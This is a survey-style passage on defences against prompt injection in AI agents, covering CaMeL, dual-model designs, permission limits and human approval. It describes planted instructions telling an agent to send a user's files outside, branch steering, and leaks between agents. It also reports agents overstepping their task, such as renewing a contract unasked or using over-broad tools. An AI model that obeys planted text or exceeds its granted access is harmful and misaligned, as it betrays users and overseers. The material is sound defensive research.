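CaMeL is an agent design that assumes a model will sometimes obey planted text and limits what can happen when it does. The Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented it. One language model, the planning model, receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another, the reading model, extracts information from untrusted content and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a rule before every tool call.

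### The two-model proposal

The split between two models is older than CaMeL. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a "privileged" model that can use tools but never reads untrusted content, and a "quarantined" model that reads such content but can't use tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and displays it to the user. The privileged model sees only the two names, not the email or the summary.

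Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort an email into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. Planted text could make the model return the wrong category, but it couldn't get instructions through.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. It also wouldn't help a user who pasted an attacker's text into her own request. Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness, which they illustrate with a request to send someone a document.

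### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a user asks her AI assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The assistant has permission to read her notes and files and to send email. Another participant, who can edit the notes, has added an instruction for any AI that reads them to send the user's files to an outside address.

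An ordinary agent would read the notes and then choose its next action with the planted text in its context. CaMeL's planning model has to work out the whole job from the request alone. It writes a program with five steps:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Extract the document's name from them.
3. Extract Bob's email address from them.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

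The program is written in a restricted form of Python. Debenedetti and colleagues chose it because language models already write Python well, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. At steps 2 and 3, the interpreter passes the notes to the reading model to get one value of a stated type, such as an email address.

The reading model may well follow the planted text, but it can only supply a value for the program to use. The program sends one document to one address. No line of it sends the user's other files, and the planted text can't make the planning model add one because that model never receives the notes.

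The weakness in the two-model proposal is that the planted text can still influence what goes into the blank. If the reading model returns the attacker's address as Bob's, every step runs as planned and the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL deals with it by attaching a provenance label to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the label records the value's sources and who may read it. The label also follows the data, so an address extracted from the notes still counts as coming from the notes. (Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels "capabilities", but they describe a piece of data, unlike Hardy's, which gave their holder access to a file.)

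Before step 5, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. A policy is a short function that checks the proposed call and the labels on its values, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. One possible policy allows an email only if every recipient is allowed to read the document. Another allows it only if the recipient's address is known and trusted. The attacker's address fails both, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

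The readers policy would also stop Bob if he were dishonest and had edited the notes so that step 2 returned the name of a confidential file. The address would be genuine, but he wouldn't be one of that file's readers.

Bob's real address may also fail the check, because the user may never have shared the document with him before. She then has to look at the address and decide whether to approve it. This is much easier than judging whether the notes contain an attack, but a busy user might still approve an attacker's address that looks very similar to Bob's.

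Rules of this kind belong to information-flow control, a field of computer security that long predates language models. *SPA* (2026) describes the field's two concerns, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality rules, such as the readers policy, stop sensitive data from reaching people who aren't allowed to have it. Integrity rules, such as the trusted-address policy, stop untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs. CaMeL keeps the labels these rules need in the interpreter, where planted text can't alter them.

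### Six patterns and what each forbids

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

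| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker's text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't see the results of its actions, and can only choose from a fixed list | Lead to the wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The agent can't change its list of tool calls after reading untrusted content | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
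| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use tools or affect how other models read theirs | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM (the two-model proposal) | The model with tools can't read untrusted content | Corrupt a value that the model passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The agent can't rewrite its program after reading untrusted content | Corrupt values inside the program |
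| Context minimisation | The model can't see the user's original wording when it writes its reply | Influence the step before the wording is removed |

CaMeL follows the fifth pattern and adds labels and policies. Simpler patterns are enough for some jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is sent to accounts, which its author could also have achieved by writing a real invoice.

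The last pattern is the only one that defends mainly against the user. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the chatbot turns his request into a database search and then deletes the request, his arguments are gone when it writes the quote.

### Tasks solved and tokens used

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. To test security, researchers pair these tasks with attackers' goals and plant instructions in the tools' output meant to make the agent pursue those goals. Each pair counts as one attack attempt.

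*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks solved without an attack and an attack success rate of zero. In the paper's own test, GPT-4o without a defence solved 83.0% of tasks, but attacks succeeded in 57.7% of attempts. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's result, so the 29-point gap in tasks solved compares two test set-ups and is only approximate.

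*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower score for CaMeL. An adapted version of CaMeL's released code solved 29 of the 97 tasks and resisted all 629 attacks. SecureClaw's own system, which lets the model choose tools as it goes, solved 59 tasks but didn't stop every attack.

Much of the loss seems to come from the policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Using GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and in 18 with them on. Using MiMo-v2.5, the number of successful runs fell from 34 to 18. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished.

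With CaMeL's security policies off, a few attacks succeeded, one of them because of the program the planning model wrote. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool and let the file's contents determine which branches ran. The file couldn't add steps to the program, but it could select any of the tools already there.

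More capable models lose less performance when they have to plan in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without policies, so these results don't include failures caused by a policy blocking a call. A better planner will write a better program, but the policy will still block any call it forbids.

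CaMeL also uses more tokens, so it costs more to run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. The medians in their table give smaller ratios, about 1.8 and 2.2. The averages in the same table are 3.6 and 6.1 times as high, so a minority of tasks must use far more tokens than the rest. Retries may be one reason, since CaMeL has the planning model write a new program when one fails.

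Using a small, cheap model to read the email may avoid part of this cost, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that this model could run on the user's own computer, so the company hosting the planning model would see her request but not her email.

### When the next step depends on the text

An engineer at the water utility might ask the maintenance agent to deal with the latest ticket for pump 3. The planning model can't determine from this request whether that means ordering a bearing, arranging a visit or closing a duplicate. It can write a branch for each of these, but the ticket may describe a fault that none of them covers.

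*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 such tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. In each task, the agent learns something partway through that changes what it must do, and finds at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. GPT-4o solved 53% of the tasks without a defence, but with CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison solved any.

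Li and colleagues chose only tasks of this kind, so a company can't use the score of zero to estimate how many of its own tasks would fail. The score does show that AgentDojo overstates how well fixed plans work, because by their count only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. DRIFT, a system that also starts from a plan but can approve changes to it, solved 30% of the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.8% of attempts, compared with 37.8% when GPT-4o had no defence.

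Ordinary problems can also break a fixed program. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) mention outdated interfaces and missing software packages. They argue that agents need to revise their plans, and that a model may have to judge whether a revision is safe. That model should see only narrow, structured information, never the raw text that prompted the change.

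*Kaer* (2026) applies a similar idea to tasks shared by several agents. If an agent fails, the planner receives only the failure condition that the agent reported. A compromised agent could still trigger an unnecessary detour by reporting a false failure, but it couldn't send the planner instructions on how to respond.

The alternative is to write many more branches beforehand. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That is a large loss,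 though smaller than one might expect from a planner that never sees the screen.

Branches in a plan also let an attacker influence which steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Nearly every plan for using the web includes a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the reading model reported it as a real one. The agent then followed its own plan, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website.

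Policies offer little protection here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The same click may accept a cookie notice or delete a file, whereas a tool for sending email always sends email. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) finds the same problem on websites, where neither browser actions nor a site's raw interfaces give a planner the full list of actions and effects it needs.

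### False answers and false invoices

CaMeL doesn't prevent false summaries. If the user asks only for a summary of the meeting notes, text planted in the notes could add a false claim to the summary, such as that a client had accepted a price he had rejected. The policy wouldn't block this because the agent takes no prohibited action.

The same problem affects actions when the user tells the agent to act on what a document says. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent, RANDORI, and attacked it in 1,296 runs across three models. Two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation was of this type, and Debenedetti and colleagues treat it as outside what CaMeL is meant to prevent.

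A label can record that the account number came from the file. But the user wanted it to come from the file, so a policy that blocks the false invoice based on that label will also block the genuine one. The bank or the user would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the supplier's account number from an earlier payment.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) separates these cases from true failures of the defence by comparing an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. A false account number would presumably mislead both agents, so the fault lies in trusting the file.

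RANDORI solved more of the banking tasks than CaMeL because Garby and colleagues let RANDORI's planning model make a controlled exception. Before the agent reads anything, the planning model can mark a particular untrusted value in the program as allowed in a protected action, such as a payment. The agent also rehearses its program in a mock environment, so it can correct mistakes without learning from an attacker's text. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI succeeded in 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. The exception also let the false payment through. When the researchers removed it, RANDORI blocked that attack, but its successful runs with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 36 to 30.

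### Labels that go missing

CaMeL's policies can fail if the labels they check are wrong. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL's interpreter treated the result as trusted. Programs often do this, for instance to put a name into a greeting. The researchers also found subtler leaks, such as a secret that affects a variable by causing the program to skip a line. An outsider can't write CaMeL's programs, so that kind of leak would occur only if the planning model happened to write code that allowed it. The researchers' own interpreter has a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data.

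Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague called Julie a summary of a company's job applicants. They had planted text in the applicant database, where an applicant might conceivably have put it. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its planning model, but it pasted the summary, which contained the text, into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated all of the instructions as its user's request, so it messaged Julie but also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

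Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a value from a tool, and data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attempts on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of attempts with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were not especially strong. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used the gap between them, which explains the improvement from 0.2% to zero.

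### Who writes the policies

In the passage Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues say prompt injection is still not solved, mainly because somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions, and that asking ordinary users to think about such rules makes him "deeply nervous".

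Several systems from 2026 have a model draft the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes one that turns an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a company's written policies into rules that software can enforce. One model writes the rules and another criticises them. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules.

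*ActGov* (2026) adds a solver, a program that searches for a case in which the drafted rules would violate a required security property. The system adopts the rules only if the solver finds no such case. This catches contradictions and gaps that a human reviewer could easily miss, but someone still has to specify the required properties.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the agent's program before it runs. CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as a rule that every incident ticket an agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed on. CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The map simplifies loops,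 so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes CaMeL's ban on tools for a model that has read untrusted text, and lets the model make any call that the flow rules permit. The paper reports that its system solved about twice as many of AgentDojo's messaging tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies, but Garby and colleagues quote a much smaller gap from the same work, eight tasks to seven out of 21. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks.

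*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns policies from records of earlier attacks and gives the agent those that seem relevant to its next task. On AgentDojo, the system cut the attack success rate to 0.42%, compared with 3.7% for the best other defence tested. Unlike CaMeL's fixed program, policies learned from old attacks offer no guarantee against new attacks.

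No set of rules will settle every case. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of her urgent emails. Only she knows which ones she considers urgent, and they want agents to ask the user in such cases. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that people who get too many questions start approving everything, as the engineer in veganmosfet's first pump demonstration did.

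## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

A company decides what its agent's login can access, whatever the agent's design. On May 1, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but most of their guidance explains how to limit an agent that could do harm. It includes a hypothetical example of a company that failed to do so.

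### The procurement agent

A company sets up a procurement agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions again. Over time, other agents come to rely on what the procurement agent tells them.

Suppose an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, such as one that looks up delivery dates, and puts requests in the tool's answers. If the agent acts on those requests, the attacker can use its permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the company is slow to notice because the log shows a trusted agent doing procurement.

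Narrower permissions would have prevented the most damage. The agencies advise limiting an agent to the resources, operations and times its job requires. This agent needs to read purchase orders and invoices, write to suppliers and approve routine payments. It doesn't need to edit contracts, and if it lacks that permission, the attacker can't change one even if he fully controls the model, though he can still request a payment. The agencies also suggest separate roles for reading and acting, so the company could have one agent read suppliers' messages and another approve payments.

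The company would have to repeat this review because tools change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write data.

Short-lived credentials would limit how long an attacker can use a stolen login. The agent would get a new login for each job, and the login would expire when the job ended. By contrast, one Cline token still worked a week after the company thought it had revoked all of them. Short-lived credentials wouldn't stop an attacker from steering the agent during a job, while its login is still valid. Someone responding to an attack has to both stop the task and cancel the login, because, according to OpenAI, stopping a task may not cancel a login already issued, and cancelling the login doesn't stop work already under way.

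The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and they want the company to refuse any agent that isn't in its register. The procurement agent already acted under a trusted identity, so the log looked normal. The delivery tool also needs its own identity, without permission to make payments, so that any request it sends directly to the payment system fails. But text that the tool passes through the agent would still lead to requests in the agent's name. Identities also let the other agents confirm that a message came from the procurement agent, but not that it is true.

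A check at each call would stop the false payment itself. The agencies describe a support agent whose software reuses permission decisions made at start-up, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling component can reach account functions that should need a fresh check, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. In the redesigned procurement system, the payment software would send every payment to a central service for approval. The service must compare the order, amount and bank account with records the agent can't alter, much as Meta's recovery service should have compared email addresses. Checking only whether the agent may approve payments would let the false payment through, because the agent has that permission.

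Even a detailed check can miss an action nobody authorised. OpenAI gives an example with no attacker, in which an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which is outside the agent's task. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for a new commitment.

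The agencies also want a person to approve actions when a mistake could do serious harm, and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. In procurement, these might include any payment to a new bank account. The review would stop the attacker at the last step only if the reviewer noticed something wrong.

Logs don't prevent attacks, but they help people notice them sooner. The agencies recommend storing logs where agents can't write to them and having a person review any request to delete them before it goes through. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of one. Narrow permissions make this sign more useful. The original procurement agent was allowed to edit contracts, so an attempt to edit one looked routine. The redesigned agent would be refused, and repeated attempts would be worth investigating.

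### Permissions that fall as the agent reads

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give an exact form to the rule David C quotes, under which an agent's permissions drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The agent may take an action only if everyone whose information influenced it could take that action themselves. If X is the set of those people, then

allowed(X) = the actions that every person in X may take.

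Each additional person whose text the agent reads can shorten the list of allowed actions but never lengthen it. If Ava, who may create calendar events, asks an agent to create one, the software allows it. But if the agent has already read a document by an outsider who may not create events, the software blocks the action without anyone having to decide whether the document contains an attack.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that a defence can't guarantee this result if it considers only the text the model receives. An authorised colleague and an attacker could write identical documents. A fixed rule based only on the text must treat both documents alike, so it will either block the colleague or let the attacker through.

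The rule is too strict for the procurement agent. A supplier is not allowed to approve payments to itself, so an agent that has read the supplier's invoice is not allowed to pay it, even though paying invoices is the agent's job. Changing the order of work sometimes helps. For example, the agent could finish the payments it has already prepared before it opens the day's mail. But Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that no order helps when a single action depends on information from two people and neither has the other's permission.

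The rule can also allow actions it should block, because it depends on a complete record of who influenced the agent. If Ava copies an outsider's text into a new document and the software records only her as the author, the outsider's lack of permission no longer counts. A mail gateway that suppresses one of two conflicting messages can change the agent's decision without writing anything. The basic rule also checks permission only by type of action, so a person who may approve payments counts as authorised for any amount and recipient unless the company adds separate rules for those.

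Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their system confines an agent's authority if five assumptions hold, including that records of influence are accurate. They tested it on small formal models and on agent tasks that only read data, so it isn't known how much ordinary work the rule would block.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

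Meta drew on Willison's lethal trifecta but broadened its third property, the ability to send data out, to include the ability to make changes. The broader property would cover the command that switched on veganmosfet's simulated pump.

Meta gives three hypothetical agents that satisfy the rule:

| Agent | What it can do | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read the web and use a traveller's private details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it composed itself |
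| Research assistant | Read any website and fill in forms | The browser has no saved logins, and the agent has little private information |
| Internal coding agent | Access and change production systems | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

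The procurement agent has all three properties because it reads invoices, uses the financial system and makes payments. Under the rule, a person would have to supervise it. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the rule well, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The rule also applies equally to an agent that can open one purchase order and an agent that can open every account in the company. Narrowing the procurement agent's access, as the agencies recommend, would therefore greatly reduce the possible loss but wouldn't exempt the agent from supervision. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

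An agent that satisfies the rule can still cause harm. The coding agent is vulnerable if someone steals a trusted author's account. The travel assistant can still give false advice, and Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answers from the rule. The assistant's safety also depends on how carefully a person checks its bookings before confirming them.

### A coding agent whose helpers have different permissions

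A coding agent usually has broad access to the project it works on, and the software opens whatever file the model names. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system that keeps a list of permissions outside the model's context and checks every tool call against it. The model still names files in text, so these permissions aren't quite Hardy's capability tokens, but the model can no longer change a file just by naming it.

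Before any agent reads the project, a model receives only the user's request and the names of the files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need, and ordinary software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on what the agents may do. A coordinating agent then divides the work among helpers. A runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again. Each helper gets its own permissions within the limit.

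Suppose the test output contains a false notice designed to get an attacker's signing key into the program. The runner may try to obey the notice, but it doesn't have permission to edit source code. The patcher has that permission because the repair requires it. If all the agents shared a single permission list, the runner would have it too.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope with real agents running on a single model, Qwen3.5-flash. The agents worked on five small Python programs, each with one bug. The researchers planted attack text in five kinds of place, including documentation and test output, and ran each combination of program and place three times under each of four sets of limits. They counted an attack as successful if its effect appeared on the disk.

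| Limits | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One list of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the planted instructions were for ordinary changes to the project. CapScope didn't make the model better at resisting those instructions either. The model generated a request for the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the software blocked it in nearly all of those 34.

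All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the coordinator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that a helper may have broader permissions than its job requires, or planted text may influence which permissions the coordinator requests for it. In two of the seven failed repairs, the patcher lacked permission to edit the relevant file because the first step hadn't predicted that it would need to. In another three, the agents had fixed the bug but ran out of time.

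Agents took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no limits, partly because they often repeated requests that the software had refused. CapScope also can't control what an allowed command does. For example, running a project's tests runs the project's own code, which is how secrets leaked when Zhu and colleagues tested Codex.

### Tools the model can't see

The runner in CapScope could still request a file edit. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) removes that option by hiding risky tools from the model. An agent isn't given a tool for sending email when asked to summarise one, and when asked to send a reply, it gets the tool only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can confirm the recipient, the tool stays hidden and the system requests outside help.

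The system plans a route to the user's goal by adding up the number of steps and a penalty for risk:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ, and the system takes the route with the lowest score. The simulated agent completed every task with λ set to 2, but with λ at 0.5 the system kept choosing a short route through a tool it was also hiding, and half the tasks that needed a risky action failed.

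In the main test, a simple program took the place of the language model and followed planted instructions whenever the tool they required was visible. This is a reasonable worst case for a defence that is supposed to work even if the model follows such instructions. When all 100 tools were visible, all 240 attacks succeeded. When only the tools needed for the next step were visible, 25% succeeded. When risky tools were hidden until a trusted step had confirmed them, none succeeded.

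Iyer and Suresh Babu then repeated the last two conditions with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Every model had a rate of exactly 25% in one condition and zero in the other. Models this different would probably not agree so closely if the test measured their resistance. The researchers had built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, or 25%, and where possible they forced the model to choose one of the few visible tools. The results therefore show that the filter works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how the models would behave if they had a choice.

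The attack rate with hidden tools also rose to 25% when planted text could forge the confirmation. Once a tool becomes visible, the system doesn't check how the agent uses it. In this benchmark, reading an email can confirm the recipient, based on the email's verified details. The sending tool may then appear while the attacker's text is still in the context. A delayed instruction, like the one Rehberger used on Gemini, might exploit this. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tasks, risk ratings and attacks themselves, and they name testing on an independent benchmark as future work.

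### Agents that choose more power than they need

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its fixed rules for tool calls stopped every attack in its tests. However, the paper assumes that an agent goes beyond what its task requires only when an attacker prompts it to. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often go beyond what their tasks require without any attacker.

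An agent asked what is on a user's calendar only needs to read the calendar. A tool that searches the user's whole workspace would also find the answer, but it would open their email and files too. Yang, Bu and colleagues wrote 544 scenarios of this kind, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. They tested real models with simulated tools, and the narrow tools sometimes returned temporary faults such as a connection error. They counted a scenario against a model if it used a powerful tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one left to try.

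Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

Faults made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but in 13 it switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. An engineer might also switch after two failures, and the agent couldn't be certain that the faults were temporary, but it had a third narrow tool that it didn't try. An attacker who can make a narrow tool fail might be able to push an agent towards a broader one, though the study didn't test this.

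General safety training didn't reliably reduce models' use of unnecessarily powerful tools. One method cut a small Qwen model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer narrow tools helped somewhat, but less once tools had begun to fail. Training aimed specifically at the problem worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

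That is still more than one scenario in four. If the narrow tool is enough, the company can withhold the powerful one. When an occasional job requires more access, the agent can request a temporary login for it.

### What people approve

Several of these designs send the difficult cases to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. As Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

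Tests with commands known to be dangerous are better evidence of how well people review an agent's commands. According to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check that now replaces most approval requests stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

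That decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. Many commands are hard to judge on their own, and asking for approval less often wouldn't make them easier to understand.

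Anthropic benefits if users accept fewer interruptions, because its agent can then work longer. The automatic check also let 116 dangerous commands through, and Rehberger's attack got past it in most attempts. Even so, the difference between 89% and 13.6% is large, and a company that relies on people to approve individual commands should take it seriously.

Developers seem to read an agent's plans carefully but click through its individual requests for approval. Hyrax infers this from the rate at which Claude Code users reject plans, which it reports as 39%. Some users may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted. Those rejections are still useful, because people know what they asked for even if they can't tell what a long command will do.

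OpenAI recommends showing a reviewer what the proposed action would do, the resource it would affect and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A buyer who sees only "Allow the agent to use the finance system?" has almost no information on which to base a decision. She can decide much better if she sees the amount, the purchase order and the receiving account, with a warning if the supplier has never used that account before.

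Those facts should come from the finance system, not from the agent's explanation. In the AIOpsDoom tests, an agent made a false diagnosis more convincing by adding a true detail. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt likewise use records kept by software, rather than the model's account, to establish who influenced an action. In the procurement case, a note that the payment request drew on text from the delivery-date tool might have been the only thing to make the buyer suspicious.

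Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. A person can stop a reply before it goes out, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way.

A company can require human approval for fewer actions by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where ordinary commands can do little damage. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Reviewers would have more time for each request, but they would still need to be able to end a task, not just refuse a single action. The model's requests included the attacker's action in 34 CapScope runs, more than once in 27 of them, and a single approval from a tired reviewer would be enough for the action to go ahead.

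### Whether to keep agents to low-risk tasks

The agencies argue that, until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. They put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. David C similarly argues that language models in general may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions.

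The agencies also ask organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, such as dropping a process that has little value. Conventional software is enough for many invoices. It can compare each one with the purchase order and stop when they don't match, and instructions written on the invoice can't make it do anything else.

OpenAI, which sells agents, favours giving an agent a narrow purpose at first and expanding it as evidence accumulates that the limits work. It warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push staff towards tools with less oversight. For example, an employee who pastes invoices into a private chatbot account bypasses all of the company's limits. Conventional software also stops when it reaches the unusual invoices that a company might want an agent to handle.

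The agencies' guidance is less strict than the advice to stick to low-risk tasks suggests. They note that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they recommend increasing an agent's access in phases and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, which a company wouldn't need if its agents did only low-risk tasks.

A company has to assess what an agent can reach as well as what it is supposed to do, because a task can seem safer than it is. Cline's agent sorted bug reports, but it had a route to the credentials for publishing the program. In the agencies' scenario, the attacker got in through a tool that the company considered low-risk.

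A company can also make a risky process safer by giving the agent only part of it. The procurement agent could read an invoice and propose a payment. Ordinary software would make the payment if the order, amount and account matched the company's records, and a person would handle the exceptions. The agent's part is fairly low-risk, even though the whole process moves money. Both the agencies and OpenAI could probably accept this arrangement.

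People might disagree about what to allow next, such as whether the agent may approve exceptions by itself after a year without a known incident. Such a year is weak evidence of safety, since nobody may have attacked the agent, or an attack may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI recommends testing an agent's safeguards with malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and a company would learn more from such tests. But research on limiting agents is still early, so a company that wants to let an agent approve unusual payments would have to produce most of the evidence itself.
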